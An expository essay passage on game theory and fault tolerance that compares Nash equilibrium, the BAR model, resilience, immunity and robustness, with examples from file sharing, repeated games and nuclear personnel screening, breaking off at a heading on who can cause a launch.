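# Whether AI and multi-agent systems should be designed to withstand irrational deviations

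## The question and the game theory it rests on

In a multi-agent system, several participants make their own choices and together produce a result. The participants may be people, firms, computers or AI programs. Examples include auctions and networks of computers that keep copies of the same records. The designer of such a system sets rules and hopes the participants will follow them. Economists mostly judge the rules by whether anyone could gain by breaking them. They ask much less often what happens to everyone else if someone breaks the rules anyway, for no reason the designer can see.

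A system can do well on the first question and very badly on the second. The gap matters most when one participant can hurt many others, as one person with access to a nuclear weapon could. The question of whether designers should protect participants against such behaviour, and what they should give up to do so, has roots in both game theory and the engineering of reliable computers. For decades the two fields made nearly opposite assumptions about how participants behave.

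### A game with a fragile equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants are called *players*. A player's *strategy* is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that could arise in the game. A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. It can represent money or anything else the player cares about.

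The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a small game that puts the two questions side by side. Some people sit at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when somebody else has gone home gets 0. With ten people, the choice facing each of them looks like this:

| | Payoff for staying | Payoff for going home |
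|---|---|---|
| All nine others stay | 2 | 1 |
| At least one other goes home | 0 | 1 |

If all ten plan to stay, nobody has a reason to change plans, since leaving alone would turn a payoff of 2 into a payoff of 1. That makes "everyone stays" a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, write σ for the whole set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy τᵢ that this player might choose,

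uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

The left side is what player i gets by switching alone, and the right side is what player i gets by sticking to the plan. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The bargaining game has a second equilibrium, in which everybody goes home, because a player who stayed behind would get 0 instead of 1.

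The formula includes only the payoff of the player who deviates, not the payoffs of the other nine. Yet when one person leaves the table, that person loses 1 and the others lose 2 each, or 18 between them. Halpern calls the equilibrium "fragile", especially when the group is large. For example, if each of 100 people has an independent 1 percent chance of leaving for no reason, the chance that all of them stay is only about 37 percent.

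A stricter standard, *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, requires a player's strategy to remain a best choice when the other players make mistakes with some tiny probability. But "everyone stays" meets that standard too, because if mistakes are rare enough, staying yields almost 2 on average and leaving still yields 1. The standard concerns whether players would still want to follow the plan, and it doesn't limit what they lose when somebody makes a mistake. Halpern lists it among several refinements of Nash equilibrium that don't address "faulty" or "unexpected" behaviour.

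A *mechanism* is the set of rules for an interaction, which a designer chooses to bring about good outcomes. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines it more precisely as a game together with a strategy that the designer recommends to each player. For computers, the recommended strategies are the protocol, the procedure by which the machines exchange messages, and the game consists of all the ways of departing from it. A *deviation* is any such departure. An *irrational deviation* is one that the designer's model of the participant's interests does not explain, whatever its real cause.

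### Arbitrary failure and self-interest

Engineers ran into the problem of unexplained behaviour through work on aircraft. According to *Software implemented fault tolerance*, a short history by the Californian research institute SRI, NASA asked the institute in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control an airplane's safety-critical functions. NASA was studying planes that would save fuel by flying with much smaller margins of stability, and these would need correct output from the computer throughout the flight to stay safe. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) describe the resulting machine in *SIFT*. Several processors carry out the same calculation, and a vote among the results masks the errors of a broken one.

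Voting works only if the healthy processors start from the same information, and a broken part can give them different information. For example, the traditional way to keep three processors' clocks together was for each clock to read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. Suppose that clock A runs slightly fast, clock B runs slightly slow, and clock C is broken. C sends out a degraded pulse, and because no two detectors are quite alike, A reads C as even faster than itself, while B reads C as even slower than itself. A and B each find that their own time is the middle value, so neither corrects itself and the two working clocks drift apart.

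A saboteur who wanted to separate A and B would have told them exactly these two lies, and yet nobody intended anything. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*: the failed component may do anything at all, including give conflicting information to different parts of the system. A *Byzantine participant*, by extension, may lie, stay silent or coordinate with others to cause harm. The name goes back to Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who retold the engineering problem as a story. Generals of the Byzantine army, camped around an enemy city, must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". (Lamport recalls that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians in the world who might mind.)

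Wensley and colleagues required the clocks to withstand the worst possible behaviour of a failed part, even behaviour that seemed "unrealistically malicious", for two reasons. Earlier engineers had listed the ways a part could fail, such as a wire stuck at one or at zero, but integrated circuits had become too complex for such lists. The failure rate acceptable in an aircraft is also too low to measure by testing, so the engineers had to prove reliability mathematically. They could leave a type of failure out of the proof only if someone could show that it was improbable enough, which nobody can do for most strange failures. The assumption of arbitrary failure was originally a response to uncertainty about how parts fail rather than to the threat of an attacker.

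Economists study how people respond to prices, taxes and contracts, and they needed a way to predict those responses. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits Nash with extending the analysis of rational choice to competitive situations in general. Myerson also grants that perfect rationality describes people poorly, since their choices in experiments are regularly inconsistent or foolish. There is still a decent argument for assuming rationality when studying institutions. If a tax fails even though every taxpayer understands it perfectly and acts in their own interest, the tax itself is flawed, and educating taxpayers will not fix it.

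A review by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), which shares its main title with the 2006 paper, contrasts the two fields. Work on fault tolerance divides participants into "good guys" and "bad guys", while game theory treats them all as players who pursue their own interests. Fault-tolerance guarantees hold only while the bad guys remain a limited fraction of the participants. Game theory can handle a system in which everyone is selfish, but it offers no guarantees once someone stops acting rationally in their own interest.

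Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, observe that protocol designers had always assumed that all computers except faulty or malicious ones would follow instructions. That was reasonable when one organisation owned all the machines. But the owner of a computer on the Internet has their own interests and can install different software to serve them.

### What lies behind an unexplained deviation

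Some deviations are slips, as when a person means to follow the rules but presses the wrong key. Others come from misunderstanding, when a person does what they intended but has the rules wrong. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern mention users who do not know how to work their software. A hardware or software fault can also cause a deviation by someone who understood the rules and meant to follow them. Other deviations are malicious. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern give the example of a user who sabotages a music-sharing service, either from concern for copyright or for the pleasure of it. Sometimes the participant is pursuing an ordinary aim that the designer had not thought of.

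No sharp line separates malice from an aim the designer did not foresee. The saboteur who cares about copyright has a reason that many people would recognise, but the designer did not write it down.

Gnutella, a music-sharing network of the early 2000s, shows how much can depend on what the designer wrote down. It was a peer-to-peer network, so users' computers passed files directly to one another without a central server. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) recorded its traffic for 24 hours over an August weekend. Of the 33,335 hosts they counted, 66 percent shared no files, or almost 70 percent after allowing for transfers that firewalls would block. The top 1 percent of the hosts that shared files gave nearly half of all responses to searches.

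Adar and Huberman worried that free riders might eventually ruin the network. Halpern focuses on the few hosts who kept it alive. A user's access to files depends only on what others share, while sharing uses bandwidth and exposes the user to lawsuits, so in theory no rational player shares anything. By this reasoning, the free riders behaved as predicted and the hosts deviated irrationally. But Halpern suggests that the hosts may have greatly enjoyed supplying everyone else's music, and asks whether that is so irrational.

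If the designer adds the pleasure of giving to the payoffs, the users' behavior is no longer puzzling, even though the users haven't changed. Their deviation was also a good thing, because the network would have had no files if the designer had somehow made every user follow the original model.

A designer can overlook the effort or expense of an action as well as the pleasure it gives. Halpern describes a one-player game in which the player sees a very long number and may guess whether it is prime. A right answer pays $10, a wrong one loses $10, and saying nothing pays $1. The only equilibrium is to give the right answer. Most people would take the dollar, because finding the answer means writing a program or perhaps buying a bigger computer, and the model leaves out that effort and expense.

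Not all seemingly irrational behaviour has a hidden reason. Anyone can make a given behaviour optimal by inventing a payoff for it, such as 1 for doing exactly that and 0 otherwise, but this works for any behaviour and so explains nothing. The clock with the degraded pulse had no preferences, and the person who pressed the wrong key regrets it at once. In their 2006 paper, Abraham and colleagues allow for users who are "simply" irrational, and expect that some fraction of users in any large system will not respond to incentives as the designer hoped. They note that this seems to be true of students in large undergraduate classes. The Gnutella case supports only the narrower claim that a designer who calls a deviation irrational may not know the reason for it.

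### The three classes of the BAR model

Since causes are so hard to read, one can try sorting participants by how they treat the protocol. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, did this for services in which computers with different owners do work for one another and no central authority controls them. (Their own test case was a shared backup service.) The letters stand for Byzantine, altruistic and rational, and each computer, or node, falls into one of these classes:

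- A *rational* node seeks the greatest benefit for itself, by a measure that the designer knows. The measure includes costs such as storage, bandwidth and the threat of fines. The node departs from the protocol if and only if departing raises its net benefit, so in a tie it complies.
- An *altruistic* node follows the protocol exactly, even when departing would pay.
- A *Byzantine* node may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason. It may be broken, misconfigured or under a hacker's control, or its owner may value something the designer does not know about, such as harm to the other users.

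A node can thus be Byzantine because of a slip, a misunderstanding, a fault, malice or an unforeseen motive. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes act alone, so they also count nodes that collude as Byzantine, even when colluding is a sensible way to serve their own interests. The Byzantine class includes every node that fits neither the model of individual self-interest nor the model of obedience.

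They include both selfish and Byzantine nodes because each of the two older models has a weakness. If a designer treats every departure from the protocol as a fault, the design needs an upper limit on the number of faults, and no such limit is believable when every owner could gain by cheating a little. But if the designer assumes that all nodes are self-interested, a single broken node may disrupt the service.

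In ordinary speech an altruist is generous, like the Gnutella user who posts music for strangers, but an "altruistic" node in the BAR model simply follows the protocol and need not be generous. Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011), who included several of the model's original authors, renamed these nodes *acquiescent* in *Regret-freedom isn't free* because readers might confuse them with Byzantine nodes that happen to be irrationally generous. "Obedient" would have been plainer, but Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern admit that the acronym needed an A.

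The change matters because a designer can rely on the two kinds of participant to different degrees. Someone who keeps uploading a file after their own download has finished because the software recommends it will probably follow next year's recommendation too, whereas someone who uploads for the joy of it may flood the network today and lose interest tomorrow. The enthusiast is as unpredictable to the protocol's designer as a saboteur, and the BAR model puts both in the Byzantine class.

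### Why a designer may want one guarantee

Different causes of deviation need different remedies. A confirmation prompt catches slips, clearer instructions help people who misread the rules, spare parts replace broken ones, and punishment may deter malicious participants. These remedies are not interchangeable, since a fine, for example, has no effect on a faulty clock. The designer must choose among them in advance, usually without knowing which cause will occur.

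The cause of a deviation may be unclear even after it happens. Aiyer and colleagues discuss a node that fails to send a required message. The node expecting the message can report the failure, but a third party has no good way to tell whether the report is true, let alone whether the first node crashed or withheld the message to save bandwidth.

A guarantee about consequences is attractive because it doesn't have to mention causes. For example, *t-immunity* guarantees that up to t deviating players never make the others worse off, whatever the deviators do. Abraham and colleagues describe an equivalent condition in which, before the game begins, chance selects up to t players and replaces their payoffs with arbitrary ones. A player whose new payoff rewards leaving the bargaining table leaves, and one whose new payoff rewards lying lies. Since some payoff would motivate any act, protection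 against every possible motive is equivalent to protection against every possible act, including slips and hardware failures. The invented payoffs are therefore useful for stating the guarantee, even though they don't explain why players deviate.

Lamport and colleagues judged that protection against arbitrary failure inherently takes a lot of resources. They saw only one way to reduce the amount, which was to assume something about the type of failure, such as that a computer may fall silent but will never give a wrong answer. A designer who has good grounds for such an assumption wastes resources by ignoring it. Lamport gives an example in a later note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Three processors can withstand one fault if they sign their messages, but without signatures it takes four. Signatures are easy to make if they only have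 to resist random malfunction, whereas resisting an intelligent enemy requires cryptography. Lamport complains that many engineers missed this distinction, rejected signatures as too demanding and used more processors than they needed.

Abraham and colleagues point out that, in the model where chance reassigns players' payoffs, a designer can use knowledge of what players might want to restrict the possible payoffs. In a file-sharing network, for example, the designer might assume that each player has either the standard payoff or one that includes pleasure in sharing. The guarantee then covers fewer cases, and it depends on the designer being right about what people might want.

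The choice of t also depends on why participants deviate. Independent slips will seldom affect many participants at once, but a bug in software they all run can make them all deviate together. The loosely synchronised design of Wensley and colleagues let processors run the same task at slightly different times, which they counted as a benefit because a brief disturbance was then less likely to corrupt all the copies in the same way. A designer who offers one guarantee for all causes need not know why any particular participant deviates, but still needs some idea of how many might do so at once.

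## Stability against gain and protection from harm

In a 2006 paper, Abraham and colleagues extended Nash equilibrium by letting whole groups deviate and by adding a condition on the payoffs of everyone who keeps to the plan.

### Resilience and immunity

Halpern uses a small game to show why deviations by groups matter. Each of several people picks 0 or 1. If they all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. "Everyone picks 0" is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone gets 0. But any two people can double their payoffs by switching together.

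*k-resilience* rules out such deals among up to k players. Write C for a group of players (a coalition), σ₋C for the planned strategies of everyone outside it, and τ for whatever its members do instead. Then σ is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players and every τ,

uᵢ(σ₋C, τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for at least one member i of C.

This means that no group of up to k players can deviate so that all its members gain. The 2006 paper uses a stricter version, in which no such group can deviate so that even one member gains. This covers cases where one member controls the rest, perhaps by hijacking their computers, threatening them or promising them a share of the proceeds.

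Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, call this strong resilience, and they also let the members of a coalition talk to one another, which can break an equilibrium. In one of their examples, a player can take a safe payoff of 1 or guess another player's secret bit, gaining 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. A blind guess pays 0 on average, so the player takes the 1 unless the other player reveals the bit.

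*t-immunity* concerns the people outside the group. Write T for a set of deviators and τ for whatever they do. Then σ is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t players and every τ,

uᵢ(σ₋T, τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every player i outside T.

The inequality is now reversed and applies to the players who follow the plan. The deviators' own payoffs don't matter.

The bargaining table example shows that resilience does not imply immunity. Each player gets 2 when everyone stays, and no player can ever get more. No group can therefore gain by deviating, so "everyone stays" is k-resilient for every k, even in the strong sense. But if even one player leaves, everyone who remains drops from 2 to 0, so the equilibrium is not 1-immune.

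In the game's other equilibrium, everyone goes home. A player who goes home gets 1 whatever the others do, so this equilibrium is t-immune for every t. It also resists every coalition that doesn't include all the players, because staying is better than going home only if everyone stays. However, players get half of what they would get if everyone stayed.

### What the combined condition adds

A set of strategies σ is *(k,t)-robust* if it is t-immune and if, in addition, no group of up to k players gains by deviating, whatever up to t others do. For the second part, take a coalition C of at most k players and a separate set T of at most t deviators. Let φ stand for what the coalition does, τ for what the deviators in T do, and σ₋CT for the planned strategies of everybody else. Then, for every choice of C, T, φ and τ,

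uᵢ(σ₋CT, φ, τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ₋T, τ) for at least one member i of C.

Nash equilibrium is the (1,0) case. With t = 0 the set T is empty, and immunity requires only that uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ), which is always true. With k = 1 the coalition is a single player, and the condition on gains becomes the Nash formula. (The formula for robustness in the 2006 paper covers only gains, so with k = 0 it would require nothing at all. The 2007 paper writes t-immunity into the definition.)

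An equilibrium can be k-resilient and t-immune without being (k,t)-robust. Suppose three trustees guard a fund, and the bank pays any cheque that two of them have signed. The plan is that nobody writes or signs a cheque. A trustee who writes one alone gets nothing, and a trustee who would sign anything does no harm as long as nobody writes a cheque. The plan is therefore 1-resilient and 1-immune. But when one trustee will sign anything, another can gain by writing a cheque, so the plan is not (1,1)-robust. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern emphasise that robustness rules out cases where strange players help a coalition to gain, or where the coalition profits from knowing who the strange players are. They call this a guarantee of "no regrets", because a player who later learns who deviated, and how, still has no reason to wish they had broken the rules.

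People can have no regrets about their choice and still be much worse off. *Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kalai, 2020) describes a game in which three Democrats and five Republicans each choose E or F. Each player gets 1 for every member of the other party who chose differently. If all the Democrats choose F and all the Republicans choose E, each Republican gets 3. If one Democrat defects to E, each Republican gets only 2, but E is still their best choice because F would give them 1. Republicans would want to switch only if at least two Democrats defected.

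Kalai measures an equilibrium by its *defection index*, the smallest number of defectors that can make the planned strategy a bad choice for somebody. The index is 2 in the party game. At the bargaining table it is 1, the lowest value a Nash equilibrium can have, because one departure makes everyone else want to leave. Kalai equates the index with the level of resilience in the 2006 paper, but the two differ at the bargaining table, where "everyone stays" is k-resilient for every k. The index corresponds instead to the condition on gains in (1,t)-robustness, which holds exactly when t is smaller than the index. It doesn't measure how much the defectors hurt the others.

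### Threats that make a system both stable and fragile

At the bargaining table, the rules make each player depend on all the others. Players can also create this dependence themselves by threatening to punish anyone who deviates.

In a thought experiment from an online forum in 2023, 100 prisoners each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it to be cool. Yet they follow a rule that everyone sets 99, and if any dial is lower than the rule requires, everyone sets 100 in the next round. The rule also applies in these punishment rounds, so a prisoner who sets less than 100 in one triggers another.

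A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 for one round lowers the temperature to (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31. This is 0.69 degrees below the usual 99, but the next round is at 100, which is 1 degree above it. A prisoner who keeps the dial at 30 forever faces (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. Neither deviation is better than staying at 99, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium, even though its outcome is horrible for the prisoners.

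If one dial jams at 30, the first round is at 98.31 degrees. The other 99 prisoners then punish in every round, which raises the temperature to 99.3, above the original 99. If they had ignored the jammed dial, the temperature would have stayed at 98.31, so the punishment does all the harm. A dial that jams at 98 is worse, because it sets off the same punishment but barely cools the room, leaving it at 99.98 degrees.

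An increase of 0.3 degrees is small only because life at 99 was already so bad. In the discussion under *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a follow-up to the original post, one participant points out that the same kind of threat can sustain a pleasant 31 degrees. If m prisoners rebel and hold their dials at 30 while the rest punish, the temperature is 100 − 0.7m, so in the long run they gain only if this is lower than the agreed temperature. That makes it possible to compare the strength of the threat with the damage from a fault:

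| Agreed temperature | Prisoners who must rebel together to gain | Rise in temperature after one dial jams at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 98 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 58 | 39.3 |
| 31 | 99 | 68.3 |

The better the agreed outcome, the more the prisoners stand to lose if the threat is carried out, so the threat can deter larger groups. For the same reason, a single fault does more harm. When the agreed temperature is 31 degrees, the rule is 98-resilient, but one jammed dial triggers the threat and takes everyone to 99.3 degrees. If the prisoners instead set their dials to 30, they need no threat, since turning a dial up only makes its owner hotter. One jammed dial could then warm the room by at most 0.7 degrees.

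These figures, like the definition of immunity, assume that the other prisoners keep following the rule. A prisoner who realised that the dial had jammed would have good reason to stop following it, because the punishment would continue anyway and turning down a second dial would lower the temperature from 99.3 to 98.6 without further penalty. The rule is therefore not (1,1)-robust either, and the prisoners might escape by abandoning it. One commenter on the follow-up simulated agents that tended to switch to strategies with better rewards, and in all ten runs every agent settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. Because those agents began with random strategies, the simulation is stronger evidence that such a rule would rarely arise than that prisoners already living under it would escape.

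### Punishment when moves sometimes go wrong

The follow-up post gives the prisoners a harsher rule, under which any deviation leads to a setting of 100 forever. A single accidental deviation then ruins every later round, whereas under the original rule it causes only one bad round for everyone.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a simpler setting for comparing such rules. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect. If they play repeatedly, threats can sustain cooperation. Under *grim trigger*, the least forgiving strategy, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

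Now suppose each player who means to cooperate has a 1 percent chance of defecting by accident on each move. The chance that both players cooperate as intended in a given round is 0.99², or about 98 percent. On average the first accident happens after about 50 rounds, and cooperation has a 13 percent chance of lasting 100 rounds. Once it ends, each player gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

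*Tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving but also handles accidents badly. If one player defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 0 while this lasts, less than if both always defected. A second accident can then leave both defecting permanently.

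A fixed, short punishment works much better here. If both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then resume cooperating, they average about 2.87 per round despite the accidents. Cheating still leaves a player worse off, because the cheater gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. A one-round punishment would be too mild, since the loss would only match the gain.

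Some participants in the discussion of the dial example argue for more mercy when players make mistakes, and these numbers support them for occasional slips. Grim trigger does better if the other player is permanently faulty or hostile. Against someone who always defects, the player with the two-round punishment returns to cooperation every third round and loses 5 each time, for an average of (−5 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1. Grim trigger loses 5 once and gets 1 from then on. A designer choosing between the two strategies therefore needs to know whether deviations are likely to be accidents or permanent faults, which is the kind of knowledge that immunity was supposed to make unnecessary. Neither strategy is immune, because the victim of an accidental defection gets −5 instead of 3 before any punishment begins.

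Incentives can also work without punishing everyone. *SNARE* (2026), which applies (k,t)-robustness to protocols that computers use to reach agreement, describes "baiting" strategies that reward a member of a coalition for exposing the others. Baiting may break up a conspiracy, but it won't help with a lone fault such as a jammed dial, because there is no coalition member to reward for reporting it.

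### Trembling hands and guaranteed minimums

Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). The definition uses altered versions of a game in which every player makes every possible move with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these altered games as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero.

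The test removes equilibria that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Suppose three people vote by majority on where to eat, and all three vote for the restaurant they all dislike. This is a Nash equilibrium because no single vote would change the result. But if there is any chance that somebody votes for the better restaurant by accident, one more vote for it might change the result, so everyone has a reason to vote for it.

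Immunity, by contrast, concerns what happens to players when up to t people certainly deviate, perhaps in the most harmful way and in coordination. A game from Yu (2018), in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, shows how far apart the two can be. Two people each choose between a movie and shopping, and each gets the following payoff:

| Own choice | The other goes to the movie | The other goes shopping |
|---|---|---|
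| Movie | 4 | 1 |
| Shopping | 3 | 0 |

The movie is the better choice for each person whatever the other does, so no tremble could make either of them prefer shopping. Both going to the movie is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is perfect. But if one of them goes shopping instead, the other's payoff falls from 4 to 1, so the equilibrium isn't 1-immune.

The same table shows how immunity differs from a maximin guarantee. A *maximin strategy* is the strategy whose worst possible result is best. Here that is the movie, which yields at least 1, while shopping could yield 0. Both players follow their maximin strategies in the equilibrium that isn't immune. A maximin strategy guarantees a player a minimum payoff however many others deviate, but that minimum may be far below what the player expected. Immunity protects the expected payoff, as long as no more than t others deviate.

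"Both go shopping" is immune because if either player goes to the movie instead, the other's payoff rises from 0 to 3. Yu proves that every finite two-player game has some immune pair of strategies. The proof replaces each player's payoff with the negative of the other's and takes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, where neither player can hurt the other any further by switching alone. Immunity by itself may therefore be worthless, since players may be immune only because they are already as badly off as a deviator could make them. A designer wants a good outcome that is both immune and an equilibrium, but such an outcome may not exist. Yu's game has no immune Nash equilibrium, whereas Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has a perfect equilibrium.

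### Who counts as harmed

The definition of immunity compares each player's payoff with uᵢ(σ), the payoff that player gets when everyone follows the plan. The result is debatable when a player loses only a windfall.

In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a best strategy whatever the others do, so honest bidding has the highest possible score on Kalai's index. If the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to a rival, and both bid honestly, the first bidder pays 6 and gains 4. Yu mentions bidders who go above an item's value because they can't bear to see a rival win. If the rival bids 9 out of spite, the first bidder pays 9 and gains only 1. The definition counts this as harm, so honest bidding isn't 1-immune. Yet the winner still paid less than the item was worth to them, and one could reasonably say they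 lost part of a bargain they had no claim to.

The Gnutella hosts lead to the opposite verdict. If the plan is that nobody shares files, a host who shares is a deviator who makes others better off, which immunity permits. When that host loses interest and stops, the others fall back to the payoff they had under the plan, and the definition counts no harm, however much they miss the music. Had the designer written "this host shares" into the plan, the same loss would violate immunity. (Abraham and colleagues remark in their 2006 paper that their results hold even for a stricter condition, under which the deviators' actions make no difference at all to the others' payoffs. Windfalls could then never arise.)

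Several papers relax the definition by allowing small losses. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) defines a version in which players who follow the plan lose less than some small amount ε. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) has a similar condition, with a maximum loss r. The prisoners who set their dials to 30 satisfy it for one deviator with r = 0.7. This tolerance is useful for minor harms, but it doesn't solve the problem of windfalls, because it treats losing 3 from a bargain the same as losing 3 from savings. A better remedy is to replace uᵢ(σ) with a floor that the designer thinks each player is entitled to. In the auction the floor could be 0, and honest bidders never fall below it. The designer then has to decide what people are entitled to, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

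It is also debatable whether the guarantee should cover the deviators themselves. Immunity does not cover them. In Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002), "faulty" players have ordinary preferences, known to all the other players, but fail to act on them. Eliaz requires that, even with up to k faulty players, the outcome is still one that the planner's rule would select given everyone's real preferences. This includes the faulty players' preferences, so the rule can protect them from their own errors.

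Fully protecting deviators, however, would remove all incentives. Nash equilibrium requires that a player who deviates alone gets no more than their equilibrium payoff, uᵢ(σ), and full protection would require that they get no less. The player would then get exactly the same payoff whatever they did, so they would have no reason to follow the plan and every threat against them would be empty. A designer can still protect deviators partly, for example by giving people a day to cancel a mistaken payment.

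Such protection also requires some view of why people deviate. Eliaz describes an Israeli election in which many Arab citizens stayed home, although they clearly preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon. He interprets their abstention as a way to punish Barak for mistreating them, even if Sharon won as a result. A voting system that treated the abstention as a mistake because it conflicted with their ranking of the candidates, and "corrected" it, would have overruled a deliberate choice.

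The case for protecting people who slip once is stronger. The definition sorts players by their strategies for the whole game, so someone who makes one harmless mistake belongs to T from then on, and the guarantee no longer protects them from saboteurs. In a long game this happens to nearly everyone. A person who slips in 1 percent of moves has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 moves without an error. Soon more than t players have deviated and the guarantee protects nobody, even if no two of them slipped at the same time. For people who make occasional mistakes, a designer would do better to limit the number of deviations in each round and keep protecting those who slip and then return to the plan.

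## The argument from one person who can harm many

Immunity can be expensive. At the bargaining table, the immune equilibrium paid each player half of what the fragile one paid, and a designer needs a reason to accept that. One reason is that some systems let a single person hurt a great many others. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will at times act in a way that no incentive explains.
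2. In some systems, one such act gravely harms many people.
3. Threats and rewards do not stop such acts.
4. Design can limit the harm at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: in those systems, protection from arbitrary acts is a reasonable goal.

Expected harm can be large even when each person is very unlikely to misuse their power. If n people hold a dangerous power, each misuses it with a small probability p per year, and one misuse does harm H, then the expected harm is about n × p × H per year. The argument doesn't apply where one person can do little harm. For example, a misbehaving host on a music-sharing network merely inconveniences a user, and one odd vote in a large election almost never matters. The argument includes the claim that threats and rewards won't prevent misuse because, if they did, a designer could keep the cheaper system and add a fine. Whether design can limit the harm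 at an acceptable cost depends on the system.

Nuclear arsenals are a good test of the first three premises because governments have worried about this problem since 1945 and left records of what they did about it.

### Unexplained acts among screened people

The United States screens the military personnel who handle its nuclear weapons under a scheme called the Personnel Reliability Program, which still operates under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022. Candidates go through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their files and an interview, and commanders are supposed to remove anyone who later proves unreliable. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the official figures:

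| Year | People in the programme | Removed that year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990 the programme removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals and alcohol for 11 percent. Another 20 percent were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable, and the rest were for criminal convictions, negligence or poor attitude.

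The figures count only people whom the programme caught, so they don't support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were still in the force at any one time in 1990. If catching an unreliable person took a year on average, about 1,900 of those eventually caught would be on duty at any moment, but if it took a month, about 160 would be. Nobody knows how many the programme never caught. A soldier who fails a marijuana test is also very different from one who would fire a missile. When Abrams publicised the earlier figures in 1985, a Defense Department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1985) that the military was satisfied with its programme, and a high removal rate can indeed be a sign that screening works.

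Removal totals can also mislead because they include removals for routine reasons. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a profile of a separate Energy Department scheme from 1992 to 2000, reports that generally fewer than 5 percent of each year's removals raised any doubt about the person's loyalty or reliability. Most removals were due to retirement, job changes or paperwork delays.

Events at one submarine base are better evidence. Bangor, in Washington State, had 1,024 screened staff, who handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower there. For weeks he had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. That July a missile fire-control technician from one of the submarines suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a former commander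 of a submarine group at the base for stabbing two people to death. In January 1990, according to the official account, another fire-control technician shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. All four men had passed the screening, and recent reviews had found nothing that would have disqualified them. The Navy learned only afterwards that the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and had claimed to be a trained assassin.

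None of them tried to use a nuclear weapon. Abrams thinks a serviceman "running amuck at the controls" is a far less significant problem than staff whose psychological disorders make them less efficient and reliable. But the first premise is only that people in such jobs will sometimes do things their employer cannot explain or predict, and four cases in about a year at one base are enough to support it.

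Insider thefts show that organisations misjudge their own people. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences) reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. It also cites a database of guarded non-nuclear sites in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts. Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, told Stanford News (2017) that a common error is to assume that background checks solve the problem. Thieves usually have ordinary motives, however, so these thefts aren't examples of behaviour that no incentive explains.

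### Who can cause a launch

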